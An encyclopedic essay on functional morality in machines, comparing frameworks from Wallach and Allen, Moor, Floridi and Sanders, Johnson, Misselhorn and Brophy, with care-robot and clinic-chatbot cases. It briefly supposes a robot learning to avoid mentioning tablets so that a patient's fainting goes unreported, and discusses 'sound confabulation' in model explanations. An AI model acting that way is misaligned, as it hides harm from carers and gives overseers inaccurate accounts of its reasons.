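# Functional morality in machines and the detection of other people's emotional reactions

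## What functional morality means

Functional morality is a machine's capacity to assess and respond to moral considerations itself. The term doesn't imply that the machine is a moral agent in the full human sense. It comes from Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and Colin Allen, a philosopher of cognitive science, who set it out in *Moral Machines* (2009). It belongs to machine ethics, a field whose practitioners try to build artificial moral agents, which are robots or programs that take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. When such a machine deals with people, much of what it has to take into account shows only in their emotional reactions to events. Neither humans nor machines can observe another person's feelings directly, so they infer them from the face, voice, posture or words.

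Engineers have always tried to make their products safe. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) argue that ordinary product safety is no longer enough once nobody can foresee how a product will act. Hundreds of engineers in different companies may contribute to one system, and sometimes none of them understands how the whole will respond to new inputs. They give the example of Allen's drive from Texas to California, when his credit card failed as he tried to buy fuel almost 2,000 miles from home because the issuer's computer had flagged the purchase as suspicious. A person on the telephone listened to his story and removed the flag. The consequences were minor, but an automated medical system might one day refuse somebody a life-saving operation in the same way. Allen, Wallach and Smit want artificial agents to act "as if they were moral agents", and they put off the question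 of whether a machine could really be one. They report that they disagree among themselves about whether a suitably programmed computer could have a mind.

### Autonomy and sensitivity

Wallach and Allen place technology on two dimensions: autonomy, which is how much a device can do without a person directing it, and sensitivity to moral considerations, which is how much morally relevant facts can change what it does. The two vary independently. A child safety lock is designed with some concern for children but has no autonomy, while an aircraft's autopilot has considerable autonomy but almost no moral sensitivity.

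Yale Scientific, a student science magazine that interviewed Wallach, puts a hammer at zero on both dimensions and gives a thermostat a little of each, since it registers temperature and can turn on a furnace. On the moral dimension, though, the thermostat is very close to the hammer. Temperature is sometimes morally relevant, because a cold room can kill a frail person, but the thermostat can't detect when it matters and reacts to a given reading in the same way whether the house holds a frail person or nobody. Philosophers call the ability to notice which features of a situation matter morally "moral sensitivity". Wallach counts its absence as one of the two main obstacles to building moral machines; the other is turning an ethical theory into something a computer can calculate. A system needs some way to detect that it is in a morally significant situation, pick out the relevant information,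 and tell when it has enough.

A care robot ranks well above the thermostat on both dimensions, though how far depends on its design. A normal human adult ranks high on both.

Operational morality occupies the lower part of this map, where machines are simple and their surroundings are confined. Designers can list the situations such a machine will meet and write a response to each, so they do all the moral thinking before it is switched on. As autonomy and sensitivity grow, they can no longer list every situation. Wallach, in *The Conscience Of The Machine*, puts the threshold at the point where engineers can no longer predict what the system will do with new inputs. Beyond that point the machine needs functional morality, meaning that it has to process a range of moral considerations itself when selecting a course of action. *From Asimov’s laws to real world challenges* gives the same account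 and adds that the growing number of possible actions will eventually be too large for any simple control architecture to handle.

A machine needs functional morality when people can no longer predict what it will do, but being unpredictable doesn't make it moral. A trading program that surprises its makers every week is not more moral as a result. The category is also wider than its definition suggests. Wallach and Allen include the autopilot because of its autonomy, though it is hard to see what moral challenge it assesses. They also include MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics that handles moral considerations in some detail but takes no actions of its own. A system can therefore have functional morality and hardly be an agent.

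Full moral agency lies at the far corner, where both dimensions are high. A full moral agent can act for moral reasons, and others can hold it responsible for what it does. It is unclear whether enough autonomy and sensitivity add up to full moral agency, because neither axis measures responsibility. Scheessele (2018), in *A Framework for Grounding the Moral Status of Intelligent Machines*, distinguishes functional morality from full moral agency. He chooses a deliberately generous definition of full moral agency and still finds that it requires a person, and that the usual lists of what makes a person all include consciousness in some form. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders offered more inclusive criteria without that requirement.

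### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, drew up the other classification that writers on the subject commonly use. He sorts agents by the way ethics enters into what they do. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), distinguishes these:

- Ethical impact agents have good or bad effects, intended or not. A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one. So are the robot camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the exploitation of children as riders.
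- Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are the device that warns a pilot of approaching ground and the cash machine that checks an account before paying out.
- Explicit ethical agents identify and process ethical information about varied situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict.
- Full ethical agents also make ethical judgements, and have in addition consciousness, intentionality (their thoughts are about things) and free will. Normal adult humans are the standard case.

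A machine can belong to one of the lower kinds without being good. A computer that a virus has configured to send spam, for example, is an implicit unethical agent, because its harmful behavior is built in. Moor recommends that builders aim for explicit agents, arguing that full agents are too ambitious a goal for now and implicit agents too modest.

For many machines, the two schemes can be treated as one, with implicit agents corresponding to operational morality and explicit agents to functional morality. The table compares the schemes, and its placement of the two care robots follows from the definitions.

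| | Autonomy | Moral sensitivity | Wallach and Allen | Moor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | None | None | Below operational morality | Impact agent at most |
| Thermostat | Slight | Almost none | Operational at most | Impact, or implicit if it has a safety limit |
| Autopilot | High | Very low | Functional | Implicit |
| Medical ethics program | Very low | High | Functional | Explicit |
| Care robot with fixed rules | Moderate | Foreseen cases only | Operational | Implicit |
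| Care robot that weighs considerations | Higher | Extends to unforeseen cases | Functional | Explicit |
| Human adult | High | High | Full moral agent | Full |

The two schemes disagree most clearly in the autopilot row. Moor (2006), in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, lists autopilots among the implicit agents because their designers built in a concern for safety. Wallach and Allen rank them higher for their autonomy, which is not a criterion in Moor's scheme. At the bottom of the scale, Moor counts a watch as a weak kind of ethical agent, while Wallach and Allen consider it only a tool.

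Wallach and Allen also separate operational from functional morality by a different test than Moor uses to separate implicit from explicit ethical agents. They ask whether the designers foresaw the situation, while Moor asks whether the machine acts *from* ethical principles or merely in accordance with them. For example, a warehouse robot could consult a short list of explicit principles before each move, in a building so regular that its makers have worked out every result in advance. Moor can call this robot explicit, but it is still operational on Wallach and Allen's test. A neural network trained on many examples of good care could cope well with cases nobody planned for, even though no one can find a principle inside it. Wallach and Allen can call that functional morality. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, also leaves room for calling the network explicit,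 since there an explicit agent need only act as if it had general principles, and the difference between implicit and explicit may be a matter of degree.

The looser wording is better if the moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy is right. In a comment on Allen's *The Future of Moral Machines*, Dancy objected that people want a machine to pick the option that suits the situation, not to follow principles. Two situations that differ very slightly may call for different options, with no rule to determine which. Juries, for example, decide whether conduct was negligent without general criteria of negligence. Allen agreed with much of this. He suggested that ethical theories may serve mainly to evaluate actions afterwards, and need not supply the reasons used in making a decision. A definition of functional morality that required a machine to reason from principles would therefore exclude a kind of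 competence that we accept in people.

More autonomy and sensitivity would move a machine towards the corner of Wallach and Allen's scheme where both are highest. In Moor's scheme, however, no amount of either would turn an explicit agent into a full one, because it would still lack consciousness, intentionality and free will. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, complains that it is often unclear whether critics of machine ethics reject only artificial full moral agents or also the more limited machines that he calls functionally moral systems.

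Words such as "judges" and "weighs" are hard to avoid when describing such machines. Moor defends their use by appealing to what Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, in which we explain a complex system by treating it as if it had beliefs, desires and goals, because an explanation in terms of its circuits or code would be too cumbersome. We can say that a word processor "believes" we have misspelt a word without thinking that it believes anything in the way that we do.

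### Recognising an emotion, having one, feeling one

Popular accounts of robots tend to conflate machines that read faces, emotional machines and machines that feel. These involve at least three capacities, and a machine might have any one of them without the others.

Emotion recognition means inferring a person's emotional state from observable signs. A program can do this and nothing else, for example by taking in a second of speech and returning the label "angry" or a number for valence (how positive or negative the emotion is). A functional emotion is an internal state that guides attention, learning and action as an emotion would. For example, a robot might have a variable that rises each time a patient stumbles and, at high values, makes the robot slow down, watch the patient's feet and drop its other tasks. This variable does some of what worry does in a nurse, but the robot could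 have it without being able to read facial expressions. Feeling is something further, and it doesn't depend on recognising emotions in others, since a newborn baby in pain feels a great deal but recognises hardly anything about anyone else's state of mind.

Feeling in the broadest sense is usually called phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when tasting a lemon. Sentience is narrower. It is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as a dog's pain when it burns its paw. In principle, a creature could experience colours but never feel pleasure or pain, which would make it phenomenally conscious but not sentient. Scheessele points out that it is hard to tell from outside whether an entity has such experiences. We observe only behaviour, and an entity might respond to injury in all the right ways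 without feeling pain.

Information is access-conscious when it is available to a system's reasoning, memory and control of action, whether or not the system feels anything. For example, someone who hears the doorbell can report it, remember it and go to the door. Wallach writes in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009) that a robot which understands people will need functional skills often associated with being aware. Such skills require access to information, but Wallach lists whether they also require experience as an open question.

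Empathy divides in a similar way into cognitive and affective kinds. Cognitive empathy means correctly representing what another person feels, as when a nurse works out from a patient's clipped answers that the patient is frightened. Affective empathy means feeling something like it oneself, as when the nurse's own stomach tightens. A skilled swindler has plenty of cognitive empathy but little affective empathy. When Moor writes that robots might understand humans through inference, although not through empathy, he means affective empathy. He proposes instead a database of human needs, with the behavioural signs to watch for. A robot that used it successfully would have cognitive empathy.

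These distinctions also affect what people owe to machines. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally, whether or not it can act morally. A newborn, for example, is a moral patient but not a moral agent. Many philosophers base this standing on sentience. Scheessele would grant a non-sentient machine roughly the standing of a tree, and holds that we need to take obligations to it seriously only once it has functional morality.

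### A patient refuses her medication

In one hypothetical case, an elderly woman lives alone with a care robot. At eight in the evening, it reminds her to take her blood pressure tablet. She pushes the cup away, raises her voice and begins to cry. "No," she says. "Leave me alone." The robot can speak, wait, ask questions, keep a record and message a nurse. It cannot make her swallow anything, and it has no information about why she refused. Her health, her privacy and her right to decide for herself are all at stake.

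An operationally moral robot follows rules that its designers wrote in advance. A patient's refusal to take medication is easy to foresee, and Wallach uses it to illustrate operational morality. The rule might tell the robot to wait fifteen minutes, repeat the reminder once, and then record the refusal and notify the nurse. The designers may also have added a branch that lowers the robot's voice and shortens the wait before it notifies the nurse whenever its software detects distress, such as tears. So a robot can recognise emotion and still be only operationally moral, because the designers decided beforehand how distress would change its behaviour. They can test every branch, but the robot cannot respond appropriately to a situation they didn't foresee. If the patient says that yesterday's tablet made her faint and no branch covers this, the robot will simply remind her again fifteen minutes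 later.

A functionally moral robot would treat her distress as evidence that something matters in the situation and that it may be missing relevant facts. It might stop the reminder and ask what is wrong. If she says that she fainted, it has reason not to press her and to tell the nurse at once. If she says that it is the anniversary of her husband's death, and the dose can safely wait until ten, it can leave her in peace for a while. If she says that she has already taken the tablet, it can check the dispenser. It should also respond differently to the same tears depending on whether the pill is a vitamin or a drug that prevents seizures. Philosophers call this reasons-responsiveness, the ability to recognise considerations as reasons and to change one's decision when they change. Both robots may end up messaging the nurse on a given evening, and an observer who saw only that evening could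 not tell them apart, because they differ in what they would have done if the facts had been different. Asking what is wrong and changing its plan do not show that the robot feels anything.

Functional morality also doesn't require the robot to settle the matter alone. Allen and colleagues wonder whether a machine that hands every hard choice to a human is autonomous enough. A review of *Moral Machines* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that this confuses being autonomous enough to do the job well with being autonomous enough to meet the definition of an artificial moral agent. Surgical robots do valuable work under a surgeon's close control. If a nurse is on call, a care robot that finds out why the woman refused and tells the nurse may have done everything anyone needed from it.

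## The criteria for counting a machine as a moral agent

Wallach and Allen's two dimensions and Moor's four kinds rank machines against one another, but they leave unclear what a machine must have to count as an agent. Other philosophers have proposed explicit criteria, which give conflicting results for the same machine. A household thermostat, the care robot that asks why its patient refused her tablet, and a language model with tools are useful cases for comparing these criteria. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to produce text of its own, and tools let it operate other software. Suppose a clinic uses one to answer patients' messages, and it can look up records, move appointments and alert a doctor.

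### Agency at a chosen level of description

The most permissive criteria come from Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, who wanted to define moral agency without mentioning minds. They begin with the thin idea that an agent is something that produces an effect on its surroundings. On that description a person is no different from an earthquake, so they add three requirements:

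- Interactivity: the system and its environment can act on each other, for example through input and output.
- Autonomy: the system can change its own state without responding directly to its environment. This is weaker than the everyday idea of autonomy, since a clock does as much when it moves its hands.
- Adaptability: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it moves from one state to another, so that it seems to learn from experience.

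Whether a system meets these requirements depends on which of its features the observer looks at. Floridi and Sanders call this choice of features a level of abstraction, and define it as a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed range of possible values, together with a statement of which feature of the system it represents. For example, three people might describe the same car at different levels of abstraction. The buyer mentions its alarm and previous owner, the mechanic its engine and paintwork, and the economist its fuel consumption and resale value.

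Floridi and Sanders illustrate the point with Menace, a machine for learning noughts and crosses that Donald Michie built from matchboxes. It has a box for each of about 300 positions, filled with coloured beads that stand for the legal moves. To make a move, the operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes a bead for each move it played. The operator doubles those beads after a draw and quadruples them after a win, so Menace eventually stops losing.

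Someone who watches a single game sees that Menace is interactive and autonomous, but doesn't see it learn. Over a whole tournament, its way of choosing moves visibly changes, so at that level Menace has all three properties and is an agent. An observer who can also look into the boxes finds that only the number of beads changed, which is part of the machine's state, while the rule for choosing moves stayed the same. At that level Menace isn't adaptive, so it isn't an agent.

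An ordinary thermostat responds to the room, but it does not meet the criteria because it does nothing unprompted and never revises its rule. Floridi later reached the same conclusion about a hospital thermostat that also receives data about patients' well-being, unless it could regulate its own criteria for operating. The care robot starts its evening reminder by itself. If it also changes how it handles refusals after finding out what has calmed the patient before, it is an agent to a nurse who watches it for a month, though perhaps not to an engineer who can read its code and memory. Whether the language model counts as an agent also depends on the observer. It can work through several steps after a single message, which makes it autonomous in the required sense, but its developers usually leave its numerical parameters unchanged while it works. The text it receives does change, and includes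 earlier messages and any notes it has saved. A patient who writes every week would therefore say that it learns her preferences, while a developer who can inspect the parameters and the notes sees an unchanging function with a longer input.

According to Floridi and Sanders, an agent has to meet only one further condition to be a moral agent. It must be capable of a "morally qualifiable" action, which is one that can cause moral good or evil. They imagine two agents in a hospital, H and W, one human and the other artificial. Both take in information about a patient, decide flexibly and improve their procedures with experience. H kills the patient and W cures her. Floridi and Sanders argue that an observer who knows all this but still can't tell which agent is human has no reason to call only one of them a moral agent.

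They separate good agents from evil ones with a threshold function *f*, which turns the values of all the observables at time *t*, written *o(t)*, into a single value. People choose a tolerance *ε*. The agent is morally good if *f(o(t)) ≤ ε* at all times, and evil if some action takes *f* above *ε*. For an email filter, *f* could be the percentage of messages that it sorts wrongly. For the hospital thermostat, *f* is the distance between the patients' actual and desired well-being.

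An inspector can check a threshold of this kind without a theory of machine minds, which helps anyone deciding whether to keep a system in service. However, most of the ethical judgement now goes into choosing the observables. If missed doses are the only observable, a care robot that bullies its patient into swallowing every tablet counts as morally good. If her distress is also an observable, an inspector could measure it afterwards, but a robot that has to stay within the limit while she is crying must detect it itself. The three requirements for agency do not include this ability, and Menace, which works with beads, meets all three without it.

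### Do these criteria admit too much?

Some surprising things meet the criteria. One of Floridi's own examples is SmartPaint, a coating whose electrical properties change when vibrations threaten to crack the structure underneath. It is an agent at one level of abstraction, and since a warning about cracks can save lives, it would seem to be a moral agent too. In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues object that avalanches, chainsaws, rabid dogs and falling roof tiles also cause suffering, and nobody calls them moral.

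Avalanches and roof tiles aren't real counterexamples, because they don't learn. The dog does, but Floridi counts search-and-rescue dogs as moral agents because they save lives, even though the search is only a game to them. Fritz and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that the label "moral agent" adds nothing. Engineers can trace a harm to a program, and repair the program or switch it off, without calling it a moral agent.

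Other critics attack the dependence on levels of abstraction, as does *Levels of abstraction and morality*. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same method but reaches a different result. It concludes that, at the designer's level, an agent that runs on a table of rules it cannot modify is not a moral agent, and its designer is fully responsible for its actions. Floridi replies that his method doesn't make all levels equally good, since we can compare them by how well they serve a purpose. That seems right, but it limits what the criteria can do. A level that hides the code may suit a patient deciding whether to rely on a machine, but it would not suit a court deciding who was at fault, because it also hides the people who wrote the code.

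Floridi and Sanders deal with part of this problem by separating accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for an outcome if it is the source of that outcome and the outcome is morally good or evil. To be responsible, it must also have had the right intentional states, such as meaning to do what it did. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother while trying to avoid both, so he is accountable but not responsible. Parents similarly correct a small child's behaviour long before they can fairly blame the child. A machine that meets the criteria is only accountable, and the appropriate sanctions are to modify it, disconnect it or delete it. Floridi compares this to raising a river's banks after a flood, which does not punish the river. Others use the word "accountable" in a stronger sense, including the philosopher Kenneth Himma, for example, who argues that accountability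 requires consciousness.

### Johnson's objection

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, thinks that this approach cuts the machine off from the people behind it. In an account of action that Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, takes from moral philosophy, five things must be true:

- The agent has mental states, including beliefs, desires and an "intending to act".
- The agent does something outwardly, such as moving an arm.
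- The mental states cause this behaviour and direct it at some state of the world.
- The behaviour has an outward effect.
- The effect falls on someone whom it can help or harm.

Johnson grants that computers can meet all of these except the requirement of mental states. A computer's internal states may cause it to send a signal that turns off a life-support machine, with real effects on the patient, but the computer has no intending to act. She explains this with two men, John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires about Mary. Both believe she is about to do something reprehensible, want to stop her and can see a gun. Only John picks it up and fires. Unlike Jack, he freely formed an intending to act.

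Defenders of machine agency can reply that some computers, such as neural networks, are not deterministic either. Johnson answers that we cannot know whether their indeterminacy is like human freedom, which she admits is somewhat mysterious. But if we can't know whether the two are alike, we can't conclude, as she does, that computers can never be moral agents. Floridi would add that we can't directly see humans' intentions either, so a test of agency should use only what we can observe.

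Johnson's stronger argument is about designers and users, and it doesn't depend on any theory of freedom. Suppose soldiers lay a landmine, and many years later a child steps on it and it explodes with nobody's help. No one intended to kill that child, but the designers' and soldiers' intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded when she stepped on it. Johnson then considers a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns from its attempts which methods work best. After a while, neither the designer nor the user knows exactly how it operates. She thinks this changes nothing, since the program learns in the way its programmers arranged. People who release something they can't predict are responsible for taking that risk.

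On this view, the thermostat, the care robot and the clinic's language model differ in complexity but have the same moral standing, and none of them acts alone. A clinic is not excused because it couldn't foresee what its model would write to a frightened patient, since it took that risk with her when it used the model.

Johnson doesn't regard machines as morally neutral, however. She calls them moral entities, closer to moral agents than natural objects are, because people build purposes into them. Brey (2014) similarly calls artefacts "moral factors" in networks of people and things. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, allows that machines may choose their actions but excuses them from responsibility because their designers determined the beliefs and desires behind those choices. This argument is plausible for a care robot with hand-written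 priorities, but less so for a language model, whose developers influence its dispositions through training rather than writing them one by one.

### Acting for reasons without experience

John Sullins, a philosopher of technology, proposed three conditions in 2006 that fall between Floridi's permissive criteria and Johnson's refusal to count machines as moral agents. They allow for a machine that acts for reasons in some reduced sense. The robot must be significantly independent of its programmers and operators. Its behaviour must make sense only if we ascribe to it an intention to do good or harm. It must also behave in a way that shows it understands its responsibility to some other moral agent. A robotic caregiver would qualify if we could explain what it does only by supposing that it believes it has a duty to its patients. A thermostat fails because we can explain its behaviour completely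 without mentioning duties. Language models write so fluently about their duties that we should give more weight to what they do with their tools than to what they write.

Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher who works on machine ethics, argues that interpretation alone, as in Dennett's intentional stance, is too weak a basis for agency because a machine could then qualify as a moral agent too easily. Builders also learn very little from the stance, because it treats the machine as a black box.

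Besides being interactive, she holds, a functional moral agent must act in particular situations without direct human control and be able to reason about moral matters. The more flexibly it can adapt, the more autonomous it is. Following David Hume, she takes a reason to be a belief combined with a pro-attitude, such as a desire. For example, someone goes to the library because she wants to read *Anna Karenina* and believes the library has a copy. Moral reasons have the same structure. A utilitarian may donate to charity because she thinks it good to maximise pleasure and believes the donation will produce the best balance of pleasure over pain.

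The machine therefore needs internal states that function as beliefs and pro-attitudes. Misselhorn calls them quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. They involve no experience, and they are about things only because programmers and users give them meaning. John Searle's Chinese room is a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese gives perfect Chinese answers by following a manual. Misselhorn replies that even if Searle is right that running a program never amounts to understanding, a machine could still have quasi-beliefs that guide its decisions. Her account of these states also answers part of Johnson's objection, although she agrees with Johnson that such a machine bears no moral responsibility.

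A thermostat's reading and setting could just about count as a quasi-belief and a quasi-desire, but neither has moral content. The care robot qualifies if one state represents the patient as frightened, another counts her fear as a reason not to press her, and together they cause it to stop. An engineer could test this by altering either state and checking whether the robot still stops. The language model is much harder to judge. It may write that it moved an appointment because the patient sounded anxious, but this doesn't show that any internal state represented her anxiety, or that such a state caused the change.

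Misselhorn's conditions are most useful for design, because they identify parts that a builder has to supply. She admits that they mainly cover the cognitive side of morality, and include emotions only as far as engineers can model them in a machine that doesn't feel. Unlike Floridi and Sanders's requirements for agency, they also presuppose an ability to detect how people feel. A robot can't stop *because* its patient is frightened unless it can detect the fear, although some moral reasons, such as having made a promise, may not depend on how anyone feels at the moment.

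### Ten criteria for opaque language models

In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) argues that nobody can locate coherent reasons inside a language model, because its processing is spread over billions of parameters. He assumes that language models are not moral agents and have no moral understanding. Instead of looking for internal reasons, he proposes ten criteria for judging whether a model's behaviour reliably approximates that of a human moral agent. The definitions and measures in the table are his, and the last column shows whether meeting the criterion would require a model to tell how people are affected.

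| Criterion | What the system must do | Possible measure | Must it tell how people are affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral concordance | Behave in line with widely accepted moral principles and norms | Expert panels rate its responses to dilemmas | Usually |
| Context sensitivity | Notice the social, cultural and situational details that matter morally, and adjust to them | Human raters score how well responses fit the context | Yes |
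| Normative integrity | Keep to a defined set of values across situations and resist bias in its data | Data audits, stress tests and comparison of outputs with the stated values | Depends on the values |
| Metaethical awareness | Acknowledge reasonable moral disagreement and its own uncertainty | Analysis of responses to ambiguous prompts | No |
| Systemic resilience | Maintain its ethical performance under attack, strain or unexpected input | Simulated attacks and monitoring under load | No |
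| Trustworthiness | Give people good grounds to rely on it | Results on other criteria, user surveys and observed reliance | Indirectly |
| Corrigibility | Change reliably in response to correction | Speed and effectiveness of the change | No |
| Partial transparency | Give useful insight into how it reached a decision | Clarity, consistency and usefulness of its explanations | No |
| Functional autonomy | Carry out morally significant tasks without constant supervision | Completion of complex tasks, within limits, without frequent help | Depends on the task |
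| Moral imagination | Find sound responses to new dilemmas, consider marginalised perspectives and criticise flawed norms | Qualitative assessment in novel scenarios | Yes |

Systemic resilience, corrigibility and functional autonomy are the easiest to measure, since an evaluator can count successful attacks, errors that recur after a correction, and requests for human help. Moral concordance, context sensitivity, metaethical awareness and partial transparency need human judges, for example in a moral Turing test that compares a machine's moral answers with people's, so the score depends partly on who judges. Normative integrity becomes measurable once somebody has written the values down. It is less clear that trustworthiness can be measured, because users may rely on a system that doesn't deserve it. Moral imagination has no obvious scale. Brophy concedes that current tools can't guarantee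 moral competence and that his criteria are partly aspirational. Stanford's HELM, an existing evaluation of language models, covers accuracy, robustness, fairness, toxicity and calibration, but it doesn't directly address moral imagination or metaethical awareness.

The criteria of moral imagination and moral concordance can also conflict. Brophy gives the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. A model trained on texts from before the American Civil War might condemn Huck, and moral imagination would require it to see past the norms in those texts. But if the model sided with Huck, a panel of judges from that period would have given it a low score for moral concordance.

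Brophy cites a 2024 study by Mittelstädt and colleagues as evidence that language models can be sensitive to context. In the study, Claude, Copilot and You.com's assistant outperformed human participants on situational-judgement tests. The result is impressive, but such tests describe the situation in words, so the test writers have already picked out most of what matters. The clinic's model may have to work from a short message from a patient who is hiding how worried she is.

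Brophy's standard for explanations is the most questionable part of the proposal. He accepts what he calls "sound confabulation", an explanation that gives good reasons for a decision but may not describe how the model reached it. He argues that people often do the same, since research in moral psychology suggests that much human moral reasoning comes after the judgement. A confabulated explanation can help a doctor decide whether an action was defensible. Brophy also expects it to help with finding faults, but it is much less useful for that because an engineer needs to know what caused the decision.

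Critics may dismiss the approach as moral fakery. Brophy accepts the comparison with an actor who plays a virtuous person without being one, provided the actor reliably does what a virtuous person would do. He adds that requiring real moral understanding before deployment would rule out most advanced AI, much of which is already in use. The actor comparison is a fair reply if the question is whether to deploy a system, but the argument from existing use is weaker, since the same facts may equally be a reason to withdraw some of the AI now in use.

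Brophy wrote his criteria for machines like the clinic's language model. A thermostat meets some of them, since it is easy to correct and hard to corrupt, but it has no context sensitivity or moral imagination to assess. For a care robot whose program is small enough for engineers to read, the criteria would be too lenient in one respect, because they would accept partial transparency even though the robot's real reasons are available.

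### Who answers for the harm

Suppose a patient tells the clinic's model that she is a little dizzy and doesn't want to be a nuisance. The model moves her urgent appointment to the following week, and she collapses at home. According to Floridi and Sanders, the model is accountable and the clinic should have it modified or switched off, but this doesn't settle whom the patient should blame.

Fritz and colleagues list eight candidates for responsibility when a machine-learning system causes harm: the system itself, its users, the managers who chose it, the organisation, the data scientists, the people who supplied the training data, the software engineers and the developers of the underlying algorithm. Nearly all the people have an excuse. For example, the managers don't understand the system and don't make the individual decisions, and the engineers couldn't foresee how it would behave after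 training. Amazon didn't intend to discriminate when it built a program to rate job applicants, but the program marked down CVs that contained the word "women's". Fritz and colleagues worry that calling such a program a moral agent will excuse the responsible people too early, since the inquiry may stop at something that nobody can blame.

Floridi, by contrast, warns that if we insist on finding a guilty individual behind every harm, we may end up blaming someone at any cost, even where many people contributed and none of them could have known it would happen. Stahl reports a bolder argument, that we should ascribe moral responsibility to computers as a practical solution because we can't reduce their actions to human ones. This seems unlikely to help the patient, since the model has no money to compensate her and would lose nothing by apologising.

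The philosopher Robert Sparrow uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody seems to be responsible. His example is an autonomous weapon that breaks the laws of war although nobody programmed or could have foreseen the violation, and nobody controlled the weapon once it was running. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is immoral. Misselhorn's more general rule is that humans must always take responsibility "in a substantial sense", and she doubts that giving the machine a human supervisor is enough. Few people can stay attentive for hours and then intervene within seconds. A supervisor who gets all her information from the machine also has little basis for doubting it, like a receptionist who approves each appointment change after reading only the model's summary, "mild symptoms, not urgent".

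Johnson's later work offers a better way to divide the blame. As Fritz and colleagues explain it, machines have causal agency and people have intentional agency, and the two combine when people use machines to reach a goal. Only people can be responsible, but to work out each person's share, we have to examine what the machine contributed. That contribution can be easy to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives the example of search engines, which influence what people see by ordering information. Fritz and colleagues accept most of Johnson's model, but think using "agency" for people, machines and the combination of the two invites misunderstanding.

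In the case of the patient who collapsed, an investigator would need to find out whether the model could recognise that she was playing down her symptoms. If the developer knew that the model often missed such signs and told the clinic, most of the blame belongs to the clinic for letting the model move urgent appointments. The developer deserves more of the blame if it knew and didn't tell the clinic.

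## What other people's emotional reactions tell a moral agent

The patient told the clinic's model that she was a little dizzy, and the model did nothing useful with that sign. Before blaming its emotion recognition, we need to know what it was meant to do with such signs. Wallach (2007) expects that robots caring for elderly people at home will need to read emotions and confusion on their faces, although he thinks many early systems will manage without emotions of their own. A machine can use what it reads in at least four ways: as a sign that harm has occurred, as a signal to learn from, as evidence of what the person values or consents to, and as a guide to how to speak to them. Different mistakes are acceptable for each use, so a builder should decide on the use before choosing a sensor.

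### Four uses for the same tears

When the woman with the care robot pushes her tablet away and cries, her tears may be a sign that something has harmed her, but they don't show what. Yesterday's faint, the anniversary of her husband's death and a robot that spoke too loudly could all produce the same expression, so the robot has to look for a cause by asking her or checking its records. It can respond to weak signs with a question, since a needless question takes only a few seconds of her time and an undetected faint could lead to a broken hip. But it shouldn't message the nurse about every frown, because a nurse who gets forty messages an evening will stop reading them.

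The robot can also learn from her reactions over several weeks. If she gets upset when it interrupts the evening news but not when it waits for the end, it should wait. A single misreading does little damage because her later reactions will correct it, but a consistent misreading is worse. If the software mistakes her look of concentration for anger, the robot will gradually learn to avoid her whenever she is doing a crossword.

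Reactions are weaker evidence of what she values or agrees to. She has said "No", and the robot can understand that without reading her face. Her face is more useful when it conflicts with her words, for example if she says "fine" and swallows the tablet with her jaw clenched, since giving in is not the same as consenting. But the robot should not treat a calm face as permission to do something she has refused or hasn't heard about. Even a strong reaction is little evidence of her values until the robot knows what she believes. If she is afraid because she has confused this tablet with one that made her sister ill, the robot should correct the mistake and ask her again.

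The robot can also use her tears to decide how to talk to her. It can lower its voice, shorten its sentences and leave pauses without knowing why she is crying, and a misreading does little harm because she only has to listen to slower speech. But changing its tone doesn't settle whether the robot should offer the tablet again. If the tablet prevents seizures, the robot still has to bring it up. A robot that used emotion recognition only to adjust its tone would keep offering the tablet even if the tablet had made her feel faint.

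### Blair's theory of distress

Other people's distress seems both to make children stop what they are doing and to teach them what not to do. James Blair, who studied psychopathy at the US National Institute of Mental Health, proposed in 1995 that humans have a "violence inhibition mechanism". Blair, Marsh and colleagues explain in *Neuro-cognitive Systems Involved in Morality* (2006) that a sad or frightened face raises the observer's arousal, draws attention and activates the brain's response to threat, so that the observer usually freezes, even without understanding that any violence is going on. *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder* cites an earlier study in which a sad face stopped children's aggression.

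When a child hits a playmate and the playmate cries, the child's brain links the idea of hitting with the unpleasant sight of the tears. After enough repetitions, the thought of hitting becomes unpleasant by itself. Blair argues in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual* that this teaches better than physical punishment does, because the victim's distress is there whenever the child hurts someone. A smack rarely comes at the same moment as the offence, and it comes only if an adult who is willing to smack is nearby. Since people and animals learn to fear whatever best predicts pain, the child may learn to fear the parent who smacks them instead of the offence.

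A robot that learns from distress could make the same mistake as the smacked child. Suppose the tablet makes the woman faint overnight, and she cries the next evening when the robot mentions the tablet. The reminder predicts her tears better than the tablet does, so a simple learning program will learn to stop mentioning tablets. She will be calmer, but nobody will hear about the fainting.

Much of Blair's evidence comes from a task that tests whether people distinguish moral rules from conventions. From the age of about 39 months, children distinguish hitting someone from talking in class. They usually judge hitting more serious, tend to think it would be wrong even if no rule forbade it, and explain why by mentioning the victim. When Judith Smetana tested this with a nonsense word, people treated "dool" as a moral offence if it made somebody cry, and as a breach of convention if the teacher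 told the offender off. Most children draw the distinction best when asked to imagine that there is no rule. Blair reports that adults with psychopathy and children with psychopathic tendencies are least likely to draw it in that condition.

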